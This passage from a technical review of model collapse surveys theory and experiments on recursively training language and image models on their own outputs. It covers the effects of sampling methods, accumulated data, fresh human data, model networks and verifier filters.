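They prove that finite samples are enough to cause collapse in the long run. In their main theorem, each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of draws from the previous curve. The spread of the curve eventually shrinks to zero, which according to Suresh and colleagues takes roughly as many generations as there are draws in each sample. The average squared distance from the original curve also grows without limit. (In *Author Correction* (2025), they changed one symbol in the theory section and none of the results.)

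Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows because the centre of the curve wanders at random, not because rare content is lost. In most chains the centre doesn't wander far. With large samples, it ends within about 0.8 original standard deviations of where it started in half of all chains, and the average distance grows only because a few chains go much further. Readers of the theorem in *Nature* could easily think that every chain moves arbitrarily far from the truth.

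*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by the probability that a single chain ends up at least a certain distance from the truth. This suits language models better than an average over many chains does, because a developer has the resources to run only one.

The list of three errors leaves out the choice of sampling method, which matters a great deal in the paper's own experiment.

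### The OPT-125M experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested for collapse in OPT-125M, a public language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. They then divided the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. These continuations became the next model's training data.

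The model generated text with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most likely partial texts at each step. The researchers ran each condition five times with different random seeds. They used real validation text to choose the best-performing model as the base for later generations, which they say may have made the collapse look milder.

In the first condition, each model made five passes over its data, and no original articles remained after the first model. The paper reports a loss of 20 to 28 perplexity points but shows the change across generations only as curves. Schaeffer and colleagues, who examined the curves in an earlier version of the paper, say perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, or about 38 to 51 from a starting value of 34.

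In the second condition, each model made ten passes over its training data, which included a random 10% of the original data in every generation. Performance declined only slightly. The perplexity scale on the plot for this condition ends at 42, compared with 60 for the first. The real data probably explains most of the difference, but the number of passes also changed, so the comparison can't measure the real data's exact effect.

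The text got much worse than one would expect from the perplexity figures. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a flawed but recognisable paragraph on architecture. Given the same passage, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with a growing amount that it would almost never have written.

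Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that it shows new content appearing that is unlike the real data, but argue that it does not show unlimited error, loss of rare content or blending of different types of content. In their view, the paper defines collapse one way but reports evidence for another kind.

### How the sampling method changes the result

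Beam search produces repetitive text even without a training loop. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), beam search with 16 beams had a repetition rate of 28.94%, compared with 0.22% for exact sampling. An OPT-125M chain trained on beam-search text was therefore learning from less varied text from the start.

Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition caused the collapse by penalising repeated words while the model wrote. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, which shows that suppressing repetition doesn't prevent collapse. But the penalty forces the model to choose less probable words, so the experiment replaced the distortion caused by repetition with one caused by the penalty.

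*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) runs a similar loop on WikiText-2 with GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2, changing only the sampling method. Each generation started from the original pretrained weights, made one pass over the data and learned only from the model-written half of each passage. The table gives results for generations 0 and 9. The diversity score falls when a text repeats its own phrases, and human text scores 88.8.

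| Sampling method | GPT-2 perplexity | SmolLM2 perplexity | SmolLM2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-way beam search | 29.3 → 78.1 | 13.4 → 88.9 | 6.8 → 2.9 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 29.2 → 44.6 | 13.4 → 23.7 | 83.0 → 24.4 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 29.3 → 49.0 | 13.4 → 21.8 | 87.4 → 47.4 |
| 50 most likely tokens | 29.3 → 48.4 | 13.4 → 19.0 | 82.6 → 57.4 |
| Exact sampling | 29.3 → 58.6 | 13.4 → 14.8 | 90.8 → 91.6 |

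Exact sampling prevented most of the collapse in SmolLM2. Over nine generations, beam search increased perplexity more than sixfold, while exact sampling increased it by about a tenth and preserved diversity. Even a temperature of 0.9 cut the diversity score by about 70%. That fits the rule that temperatures multiply, since nine rounds at 0.9 have the same effect as sampling once at about 0.39.

Exact sampling does not always prevent collapse. When it was used with GPT-2, the model's perplexity doubled, and its diversity score rose from 94.9 to 99.8, well above that of human text. A measure of overall similarity to human writing fell from 90.2 to 7.2 out of 100. The probable cause is imperfect fitting. A weak model gives a little probability to many wrong words, and exact sampling does not filter them out, so the next model trains on them. Collapse can therefore produce disordered text as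 well as repetitive text, and a test for repeated phrases would not detect the disorder.

### Replayed random draws

The rapid loss of variety under a replayed random seed was not peculiar to the two StableLM models. *Break Step* compared replayed and separate seeds in eight models, again using the ratio of distinct four-word phrases after three generations:

| Model | Replayed shared seed | Separate seeds | Text with separate seeds |
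|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-3B | 0.051 | 1.000 | Changed slowly |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.070 | 0.996 | Became incoherent |
| Minitron-4B | 0.099 | 0.999 | Changed slowly |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 0.152 | 0.999 | Changed slowly |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.280 | 0.992 | Became incoherent |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.285 | 0.981 | Became incoherent |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.377 | 0.999 | Changed slowly |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.969 | 0.999 | Changed slowly |

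Seven of the eight models lost most of their variety with the replayed seed but kept almost all of it without that seed. In the StableLM and Minitron chains, a single phrase ended up in at least 99% of texts.

Changing the seed afterwards did not undo the damage. When the third-generation StableLM-2 model generated texts with separate seeds, the ratio recovered to 0.82, but 46% of the texts still opened with the dominant phrase, because the loop had trained it into the model's weights. The damage could also spread to texts with other seeds. In a StableLM-3B chain where only 30% of the texts shared the replayed seed, the rest began to lose variety about two generations later.

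The incoherent models are an extreme case of disorder that phrase counts don't detect. With separate seeds, Granite's phrase ratio stayed above 0.99 over three generations, while the share of its texts containing long runs of symbols rose from 1% to 93%.

At a temperature of 0.7, replaying the seed made no clear difference. Even with separate seeds, variety fell slowly, from 0.991 to 0.916 over six generations in StableLM-2, as expected when a lower temperature narrows sampling. At a temperature of 1, variety with separate seeds stayed at 0.999 for five generations.

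Most conditions in *Break Step* had only one chain, and all the models were small. But the gap between 0.05 and 1.0 is far too large to be a chance difference between runs, and the three models retested with a second seed gave the same result. The finding can't explain the OPT-125M experiment, because beam search makes no random draws. But it means that any report of rapid collapse under random sampling should be checked for how the software set its seeds.

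### Losses that ordinary measures miss

A model can lose variety while its usual test scores improve. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) tracked this by measuring entropy on a fixed set of 2,000 prompts and perplexity on real text. In five chains of a small model trained on children's stories, entropy fell below half its starting value at a median of generation 4. Perplexity rose above five times its lowest value in generation 6 and stayed there. Entropy fell first in all five chains.

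A GPT-2 chain trained on WikiText-2 followed the same order:

| Generation | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 |

Someone who watched only perplexity would have thought the first two generations were improvements. But how much warning a developer gets depends on the thresholds. In the GPT-2 chain, entropy first fell below half its starting value in generation 4, when perplexity had already doubled from its low point. Zhang's rule would not count the collapse as visible until generation 7. A developer who reacted to the first clear rise in perplexity would have been warned at most slightly later than one who waited for entropy to halve.

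The design also helps to explain why perplexity looked healthy at first, since the early generations still learned partly from real text. In the chains on children's stories, the planned share of synthetic text was 25% in generation 1, 50% in generation 2 and 75% in generation 3, and there was no real text from generation 4 onwards. The models generated text at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, so a fall in entropy was to be expected.

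Zhang also claims that models become harder to repair before the damage is visible, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from a single chain. After brief training on a mix with 0.5% real text, the models from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 reached perplexities of 63.9, 57.3, 92.0 and 123.9. The generation 4 model, which should already have been in hidden decline, recovered best. Longer training with 10% real text brought all four to between 37 and 41. This counts against what Xie and Hu report as the general view, that collapse is practically irreversible. But perplexity could recover without the rare content coming back.

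Zhang's system cut the share of synthetic text whenever entropy fell. This prevented visible collapse in all five chains, with a final perplexity of 11.9, but it worked no better than holding the synthetic share constant at 27%, the system's average, which gave 10.9. Zhang points out that a developer wouldn't know the right constant in advance.

Another early sign of collapse is that the model more often gives a single next token a very high probability. *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta et al., 2024) found that after five rounds of self-training on Wikipedia text, the most likely token had a probability above 0.9 in more than half of cases. With scientific abstracts, the share was still below half after ten rounds. The speed of collapse therefore depends on the kind of text as well as on the model and the sampling method.

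### Predicting the loss of rare content

Running a full chain for every possible training recipe would be expensive. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, offer a cheaper way to estimate the risk, which they tested on small generators of points and images. It works in three steps:

1. Train many separate models for one generation each, on datasets that contain different numbers of rare examples.
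2. Measure how often each model produces the rare type, and use this to calculate the probability that a dataset with $x$ rare examples leads to one with $y$ in the next generation.
3. Chain these probabilities together to get the risk after several generations.

For six generations, the formula is

$$R = \mu\, P_0 P_1 P_2 P_3 P_4 P_5\, h$$

where $\mu$ gives the probability of each starting count, each $P$ holds the probabilities of moving from one count to another, and $h$ is the chance that a model trained on a given final count fails the test. A model fails if its most typical rare examples have fallen below half their original share. The method extends the calculation for the regional word by replacing the assumption of perfect copying with measurements of what a real model does.

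In one test, each generation trained on 128 points, including 40 new real points, and the rare type made up 5% of the real data. The researchers added random noise to the synthetic points between generations. For two patterns of noise, the method predicted failure risks of 25.6% and 50.2%, and the full chains failed 26.4% and 52.4% of the time. The average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points for nine of the ten kinds of generator, and 16.4 points for the tenth, whose behaviour changed between generations in a way that the single-generation models did not capture.

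The image experiment shows why counting the outputs in a rare class is not enough to detect collapse. After the image model had been through six rounds of training on small pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the model's outputs as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise had moved other items into the "bag" class and moved real bags away from its centre.

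Despite the paper's title, the method needs some multi-generation data, because short pilot chains at a few settings supplied the outputs for the single-generation training. It also needs a definition of the rare content in advance, which is easy for bags but much harder for a language model, whose rare content includes millions of facts and turns of phrase that nobody has listed.

### Does collapse threaten AI progress?

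Shumailov and colleagues warned that text from language models would pollute the training data of later models, and that companies with copies of web pages from before the technology spread would have an advantage. Press coverage gave stronger warnings. Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs* reported researchers' view that training on AI text could be disastrous if it continued unchecked, although it added that the tools wouldn't simply stop working.

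Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the alarming results come from experiments that delete all existing data after each generation and train only on the newest model's outputs. They argue that in practice new AI text joins older pages on the internet without replacing them, and that the leading laboratories already hold large collections of human text. They conclude that average error on real data will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit.

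This is a good answer to the prediction that future models will be useless. The founding experiment supports it, since the loss was much smaller when 10% of the real data was kept. *Wu and colleagues* add a theoretical reason to doubt that synthetic data is harmful in itself. In their analysis, a model can train entirely on another model's outputs without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources.

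The reply is weaker on rare content. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, under exact copying, the time until all variety disappears is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they say, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. But the formula gives the time until all variety is gone, and rare content can disappear much sooner. A fact that appears once in a quadrillion tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample of the same size. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect models to lose some rare content, but say only that it is unclear how much and how quickly.

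Their argument also concerns pretraining, where old data remains available. Fine-tuning and preference training often replace the old data, as in the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues. A company that repeats such training with narrowed sampling could lose variety in its models' answers even if its pretraining data contained no AI text.

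## How older outputs and human data change the loop

In most of the chains described so far, each model was trained mainly on the outputs of the one before it. But developers often keep older outputs, human text or both in the training data. Older outputs dilute each new error, so the chain changes more slowly. Human text can have a stronger effect because it pulls the chain back towards the same point in every generation.

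### Averaging the last few generations

Suppose each model copies the average of the last $k$ generations, with equal weights. In a third-order loop, the share of outputs that show a habit is then

$$x_t = \frac{x_{t-1} + x_{t-2} + x_{t-3}}{3} + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the chance error from finite samples. To see what one error does in the long run, consider the quantity

$$C_t = x_t + \tfrac{2}{3}\,x_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,x_{t-2}$$

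Substituting the first formula into the second shows that $C_t$ stays constant unless a new error occurs. A single error $e$ raises $C_t$ by $e$. Once the chain settles at one value, $C_t$ is $1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} = 2$ times that value, so the error moves that value by $e/2$. After an error of 1 percentage point, the next five models are 0.33, 0.44, 0.59, 0.46 and 0.50 points above the old level, and the chain settles at 0.50.

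For any $k$, the coefficients in $C_t$ add up to the mean lag, which is the average age of the training outputs in generations:

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + k}{k} = \frac{k+1}{2}$$

The lasting shift is therefore the error divided by $(k+1)/2$. At $k = 3$, the shift is half as large as in a first-order loop, and the variance of drift is a quarter as large. In the example of a habit that starts at 10%, with 1,000 outputs per generation, the typical distance from 10% after 25 generations is roughly half the 4.7 points of a first-order loop.

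In that comparison, each generation adds 1,000 outputs, so a third-order model trains on 3,000. If each generation adds only a third as many, to keep the training set at 1,000, each batch is noisier and the variance falls only to three-quarters of its first-order value.

Older outputs also protect rare content. Suppose a word appears once in each of the last three batches. A third-order loop loses the word within three generations only if none of the next three batches contains it, which has a probability of about 14%. In a first-order loop that starts with one expected appearance, the probability of losing the word within three generations is 63%.

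### Slower amplification

Order has a weaker effect on a tendency that something favours. Take a rare habit that grows by 10% a generation in a first-order loop. In a second-order loop, each model shows it 1.1 times as often as the average of the last two:

$$x_t = 1.1 \times \frac{x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}}{2}$$

If the habit grows by a constant factor $g$, then $g^2 = 0.55g + 0.55$, which gives $g \approx 1.066$. The habit now grows by 6.6% a generation, so it doubles in about 11 generations instead of 7.

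| Order | Lasting part of a chance error | Drift variance, relative to order 1 | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 67% | 44% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 33% | 11% | 3.3% |

The growth rate is roughly 10% divided by the mean lag. It stays above zero for any fixed order, because every new model exceeds the average it learned from and then raises the next average. If developers keep every generation's outputs, the same habit grows in proportion to $t^{0.1}$ and takes more than 600 generations to double. The growth of desirable tendencies slows just as much, so a developer who wants a loop to improve a skill has a reason to discard old outputs.

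### Keeping all the data

The simplest case of full accumulation is estimating an average, such as the typical length of a text. In each round, the model produces $n$ new values centred on its current estimate, and developers add them to the pool and average everything. If $U_t$ is the chance error in the average of the new batch, the estimate becomes

$$Y_t = \frac{(t-1)\,Y_{t-1} + (Y_{t-1} + U_t)}{t} = Y_{t-1} + \frac{U_t}{t}$$

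Each error enters with a weight of $1/t$, so its variance enters with a weight of $1/t^2$. The total variance, relative to the first model's, is

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.645$$

The error never disappears, but it stays bounded however long the loop runs. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved this for linear regression. They also considered a rule that discards old data but makes each new synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated pool would have been. The squared errors, relative to the first model's, are as follows:

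| Data rule | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10 | 100 |
| Replace, with growing synthetic datasets | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Accumulate | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Larger datasets therefore explain only part of the benefit. The rest comes from keeping data that later errors have not affected.

Their experiments with language models followed the same pattern. They trained a GPT-2 model with 9 million weights and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories totalling 470 million tokens. In each generation, the latest model produced a dataset of the same size, and they trained a new model from scratch. When the new dataset replaced the earlier data, error on held-out stories rose for every model, and faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When they added it to the earlier data, error stayed level or fell. Replacing the data with ever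 larger synthetic datasets still made the models worse, though more slowly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the "real" data was synthetic too. But it came from outside the sequence of models being trained, and keeping it was enough to stabilise the loop.

Accumulation worked less well for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces. Error still rose when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when new data replaced old. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

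### How general the bound is

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the bound to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression. Under accumulation, efficiency stays at or above $6/\pi^2$, or about 61%. However many synthetic datasets join the pool, the model is about as accurate as one trained on at least 61% of the original real data alone. This holds even though the real share of the pool falls to $1/t$ by generation $t$. Under replace, efficiency falls to $1/t$.

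The bound limits the damage from synthetic data but doesn't make that data useful. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that keeping the first estimate and ignoring every synthetic value would give a relative error of 1, which is lower than 1.645. Giving the first batch more weight than later ones also beats equal weighting when most new data is synthetic.

Dey and Donoho's proof also assumes very large samples in each generation. Barzilai and Shamir later proved guarantees for models fitted by maximum likelihood, but their main result needs sample sizes to grow with the number of generations, as Amin and colleagues note. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) states that with a fixed sample size, the guarantee covers only a limited number of generations.

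A larger limitation is that the sum of $1/t^2$ covers only chance errors, not consistent ones such as those from a temperature other than 1. In the earlier two-answer example at a temperature of 0.8, the more common answer went from 60% to 78% in five generations. Under full accumulation, it would need well over a hundred generations to reach 78%, but it would keep rising. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier proof of the general case, which shows that without new human data, a model in an accumulating loop with altered temperature very probably ends up either giving a single outcome almost all the probability or making all outcomes almost equally likely.

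Amin and colleagues study a classification loop in which the previous model labels a share of the new examples and the true rule labels the rest. They prove that, for some problems, choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on the pooled data can stop producing better classifiers once the model supplies more than half of the new labels. Where the previous model is wrong, most of the new labels are then wrong too, so the classifier that fits best may repeat the mistake. They also construct methods that, with unlimited computation, learn the correct rule whenever the model supplies less than 100% of the new labels.

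### Human data as an anchor

In the running example, making 10% of each generation's 1,000 training texts new human ones kept the spread between chains at around 2 percentage points. The reason is that if a chain is $d$ points from the human level of 10%, human text shrinks the distance to $0.9d$ before sampling adds new noise. When the spread between chains has settled, its variance $V$ satisfies

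$$V = 0.9^2\,V + v \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{v}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.3\,v$$

where $v$ is the variance of one generation's noise. With a typical random move of 0.95 points, the spread levels off near 2.2 points. A human share of 1% gives about 6.6 points, and a share of 50% gives 1.1, so most of the benefit comes from the first few per cent.

This works fully only if the human texts are new each time. If developers reuse the same 100 texts, those texts have a sampling error of about 3 points. A set in which 13% show the habit would keep the chain near 13% indefinitely. Anything missing from the set also stays missing, whereas a new sample can reintroduce it.

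Alemohammad and colleagues compared these cases with image generators:

- **Fully synthetic loop.** Generated faces developed cross-hatched marks that grew stronger in every generation, and handwritten digits became illegible by the tenth. When the researchers favoured typical samples, the digits stayed legible but lost almost all their variety.
- **Fixed real data.** Quality and variety still declined, but more slowly, and the cross-hatching was fainter. They conclude that a fixed set of real images only delays the damage.
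- **Fresh real data.** With enough new real images in each generation, quality and variety held up, and the result did not depend on the first model.

The anchor calculation supports the ranking but not the claim that fixed data only delays the damage. If sampling noise were the only source of error, any constant share of fixed data would keep the error bounded. Real image generators also make systematic errors, which can level off much higher than the error from sampling noise.

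Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, follow a similar formula when their errors are small. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, show that an error made $m$ generations ago counts $(1-a)^{2m}$ times as much as a new one, where $a$ is the share of fresh real data. An error therefore keeps 12% of its weight after ten generations with 10% fresh data, and 25% after just one generation with 50%. In their test on artificial data, the chain with 10% fresh data had scattered widely by generation 20, the one with 50% had spread moderately, and the one with 90% looked much as it did at the start.

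Even with perfect learning, these models don't match the real data exactly, because sampling stops just before all the noise is removed. The limiting distribution that Khelifa and colleagues derived in their other paper is a mixture of copies of the real data, each blurred by one or more of these early stops. The copies are blurred $1/a$ times on average, which is ten times with 10% fresh data and twice with 50%, and fine detail disappears first. They prove that changing the sampling procedure to stop closer to the end in each successive generation keeps the blur from compounding, which adding human data cannot do.

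### How much human data is enough

A small share of human text is much less effective against selection than against noise. In the two-answer example at a temperature of 0.8, if 10% of the training text is human and gives the first answer 60% of the time, that answer's share still rises to about 92%. If half the text is human, the share levels off at 63%.

Marchi and colleagues look for a human-to-synthetic ratio that guarantees stability at any temperature when all data accumulates. An earlier analysis used the straight-line distance between probability distributions, which can be misleadingly small when there are many outcomes. Two distributions over 10,000 outcomes can be only 0.02 apart by this measure even if they have no outcomes in common. Marchi and colleagues use a measure that keeps such distributions far apart and obtain a larger ratio, which grows as the number of outcomes increases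 and as the least likely outcome becomes rarer.

This ratio is sufficient, but the proof doesn't show it is necessary. For a choice between two answers with a 60/40 split and a temperature of 1, the theorem requires more than 12 human examples per synthetic one, although any constant human share would be enough there. For a language model with tens of thousands of tokens, it would require billions. The result shows that the earlier guarantee was weaker than it looked, but it doesn't give developers a ratio they can use.

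"Strong Model Collapse", a 2025 paper by Dohmatob and colleagues, uses its title for cases where even a small, constant share of flawed synthetic data stops a model from improving as its dataset grows. Suppose 99% of the data is human text that shows a habit 10% of the time, and 1% comes from a model that shows it 20% of the time. With unlimited data, a new model trained on this mix settles at 10.1%, which is 0.1 percentage points above the human rate. Once the dataset has about 90,000 texts, this fixed error is as large as the sampling error, and more data of the same kind helps less and less.

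This is collapse under the definition that counts any lasting shortfall, although an error of 0.1 points would rarely matter. The example also assumes that the source of synthetic data never improves. If each model in the loop is more accurate than the last, the flaw in the synthetic data can shrink along with the model's error.

### Can the human share fall to zero?

Two results from 2026 seem to conflict on what happens if the human share $a_t$ gradually vanishes. In January, Zenil published a proof in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* that such a loop degenerates. In November, Turgeman and Tirer proved that a loop can avoid collapse, and even converge on the truth, if the human share doesn't fall too fast.

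In Zenil's model, each generation learns from a mixture of outside data and the previous model's outputs. The average of its outputs, $m_t$, follows

$$m_{t+1} = (1-a_t)\,m_t + a_t\,m_{\text{human}} + \text{noise}$$

The noise has the same variance in every generation. As $a_t$ approaches zero, the pull towards the human average weakens and the noise accumulates. A separate argument covers loops with no outside data.

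Turgeman and Tirer study a loop that estimates the average and spread of a bell curve. It keeps all data and doesn't distinguish human examples from synthetic ones. If generation $t$ adds $n_t$ examples and brings the total to $N_{t+1}$, the estimates converge on the true values exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} a_t\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Each term is the fraction of the whole pool made up of newly added human examples, which is roughly $a_t/t$ when batches are equal in size. A human share of $1/\ln t$ of each new batch meets the condition, but a share of $1/\sqrt{t}$ does not. At generation 10,000, these shares are about 11% and 1%.

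The results are compatible because they make different assumptions about old data and noise. Zenil's loop is first-order and discards old outputs, so each generation's noise affects the next model in full. Turgeman and Tirer's loop keeps old outputs, so noise from generation $t$ enters with a weight of about $1/t$. A share of human data that shrinks toward zero can correct errors that shrink this quickly, but not errors that stay the same size.

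They also define failure differently. For Turgeman and Tirer, a loop fails if its error does not approach zero. The squared error of the loop's average never exceeds twice its starting value, even if the loop adds no human data after the first batch. The error in Zenil's equation can grow without limit, but it may grow slowly. With a human share of $1/\ln t$, the variance is only about 3.7 times one generation's noise after 1,000 generations, and 7.2 times after a million.

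The accumulating model is therefore closer to pretraining, and Zenil's is closer to repeated fine-tuning on the latest outputs. Zenil counts simulator results and independent checks as outside data, so the proof does not cover every loop without human text. Neither calculation includes altered sampling or a judge's preferences.

For a developer, the speed of convergence matters more than its limit. Turgeman and Tirer find a sharp threshold when half of the new data is human. Above it, error falls at the same rate as with human data alone. With a 10% human share, halving the squared error requires 32 times as much data, and with a 1% share about $10^{15}$ times as much. With a human share of 5% to 10% and a million examples in the pool, perfectly removing the synthetic examples would reduce the squared error about a thousandfold. About a third of new web pages show signs of AI authorship,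 so new web pages would still be above the threshold if the simple model applied to them.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained diffusion models on small photographs. When they added any constant share of new real images, image quality stayed better than in the first generation. Quality never improved without new real images. When the share was low, quality stopped improving after a while, which the theory does not predict.

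### Networks of models that train on one another

Models also learn from other companies' models, so human data can reach them indirectly. Wu and colleagues give an exact condition for collapse when each model trains only on the newest outputs of its sources. A model collapses if any of its data comes, directly or through other models, from a model that has no direct or indirect access to a stable source. Human data is a stable source, and so is a frozen model, because its errors do not grow.

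One of their examples has two stable sources, A and B, and four models:

| Model | Learns from | Collapses? |
|---|---|---|
| C | A and B | No |
| D | Only itself | Yes |
| E | B and D | Yes |
| F | Only C | No |

E collapses even though it learns from a stable source, because D's growing errors keep entering its data. Direct access to human text therefore doesn't protect a model from collapse if it also learns from a closed loop.

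Wei and colleagues examine whether small disturbances fade in a network of models. They give each model a factor that limits how much retraining can multiply a disturbance in its synthetic data. Suppose two companies' models get all their synthetic data from each other, with factors of 1.5 and 0.4. A disturbance that passes through both models shrinks to at most $1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$ of its size, so the pair is stable even though one model can magnify errors. With factors of 1.5 and 0.8, the product is 1.2, and stability is no longer guaranteed.

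A shared pool of text also averages out chance errors. If four similar models contribute equally and train on the pool, their common drift has a quarter of the variance that a single model's drift would have. The pool does not average out errors that all four share. Zenil uses this reasoning to extend the degeneration proof to groups of models, concluding that as outside data vanishes, the models converge to a consensus that preserves their shared errors.

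Training models on one another's outputs also makes them more alike, as Wei and colleagues prove for networks in which companies have different human data. Suppose a habit appears in 5% of one company's human text and 15% of another's. Trained separately, their models would show it at those rates. If each model instead learns from 10% of its own company's human text and 90% from an equal mix of both models' outputs, the rates settle at 9.5% and 10.5%. Human data keeps the average at 10%, but the difference between the models shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1.

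## Filters and checks that bring in outside information

Filtering can bring outside information into a loop, as adding human text does. Even if a model writes every training example, the choice of which ones to keep can give the next model information its predecessor lacked. As a working principle, a filter repairs a loop to the extent that the information it adds is correct and new to the models. If the information is wrong, the next model learns the same mistake.

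### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, test this principle on linear regression, where a model estimates a set of coefficients. The model generates data, a verifier accepts the points that roughly fit its own estimate of the coefficients, and the next model learns only from those points. They prove that if the number of accepted points keeps growing, the model converges on the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but on the same estimate.

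For a single number, the process looks like this:

$$m_{t+1} = c + \rho\,(m_t - c)$$

Here $m_t$ is the model's estimate, $c$ is the verifier's, and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the true value is 10%, the verifier's estimate is 12%, the model starts at 5%, and $\rho = 0.5$. The next three models' estimates are 8.5%, 10.25% and 11.1%, and later ones approach 12%. The error falls from 5 points to 0.25 in two generations, then climbs toward 2. If the model started at 11%, its error would grow in every generation, from 1 point toward 2.

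Selecting among a model's outputs can by itself bring outside information into the loop, as an image experiment by Yi and colleagues shows. They trained a generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its outputs that a second network, the verifier, rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image error, where lower is better, it scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. The best verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 digits, so the loop gained indirect access to them. Verifiers trained on fewer real digits brought smaller gains, and some made the generator worse.

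A verifier can help even when it makes mistakes. Feng et al. (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that imperfect verifiers could prevent collapse in news summarisation and in a matrix calculation.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, prove that filtering by a model's own confidence can prevent collapse even without real data. This seems to contradict the principle, but their guarantee is about stability. Random sampling produces some mistakes to which the model assigns low probability, and a confidence filter can stop these from spreading. The filter preserves knowledge already in the line of models, but can't correct a mistake the model makes confidently. It can also reduce variety, as in the trivia experiment by Sumit and colleagues, where entropy fell faster with such a filter.

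### Publishing what is likely or what meets a standard

Riis's second theorem concerns models that learn from a shared body of text and add to it. Each model predicts the next word from the previous few, but it can also look a fixed number of words ahead and favour continuations that will remain acceptable. The result depends on what counts as acceptable.

Under descriptive publication, models publish whatever the existing text makes likely. Riis proves that once such text stops changing, it is shallow, meaning a model with the same short memory and no lookahead could have written it. Under normative publication, the text must meet a standard that requires longer-range structure, which can then survive indefinitely.

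Suppose a model predicts each word from only the previous two, and begins half its sentences with "The key to the cabinet" and half with "The keys to the cabinet". The two words before the verb are always "the cabinet", so the model picks "is" or "are" at random and gets half the sentences right. If all its sentences are published, the link between subject and verb disappears from the text. If an editor publishes ungrammatical sentences only a quarter as often as grammatical ones, 80% of the published sentences are correct in every generation. The model still can't produce the pattern reliably, but a model that uses more of the preceding words could learn it from the published text.

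Riis measures this surviving structure as the KL divergence between the published text and what a short-memory model would write after learning from it. It can be at most $L \log_2 s$ bits, where $L$ is the number of words of lookahead and $s$ is the size of the vocabulary. With five words and a lookahead of two, the limit is 4.64 bits. In a 40-generation calculation with those settings, the divergence fell almost to zero under descriptive publication and levelled off above zero under normative publication. (The paper gives the final level as 0.109 in one place and 2.57 bits in another.)

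The normative result covers only "soft" rules, which make poor text rarer without banning it, and the models studied are far simpler than modern language models. The theorem also doesn't show that the standard is a good one. Even a good standard can remove useful material. Riis notes that publishing only finished proofs or working code makes successful results easier to imitate, but hides the failed attempts from which a later model might learn to search or debug.

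### A test with three filters

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, from May 2026, tested whether it matters how a filter chooses. The researchers ran reset loops with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two public language models, starting from 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each of ten generations, the current model continued 50,000 short prompts at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on the results. They compared three conditions, with five random seeds each:

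- **No filter:** they kept every passage.
- **Random filter:** they kept a random 70%.
- **Quality filter:** they kept the 70% that scored highest with a separate model, LLaMA-2-13B. It assessed whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

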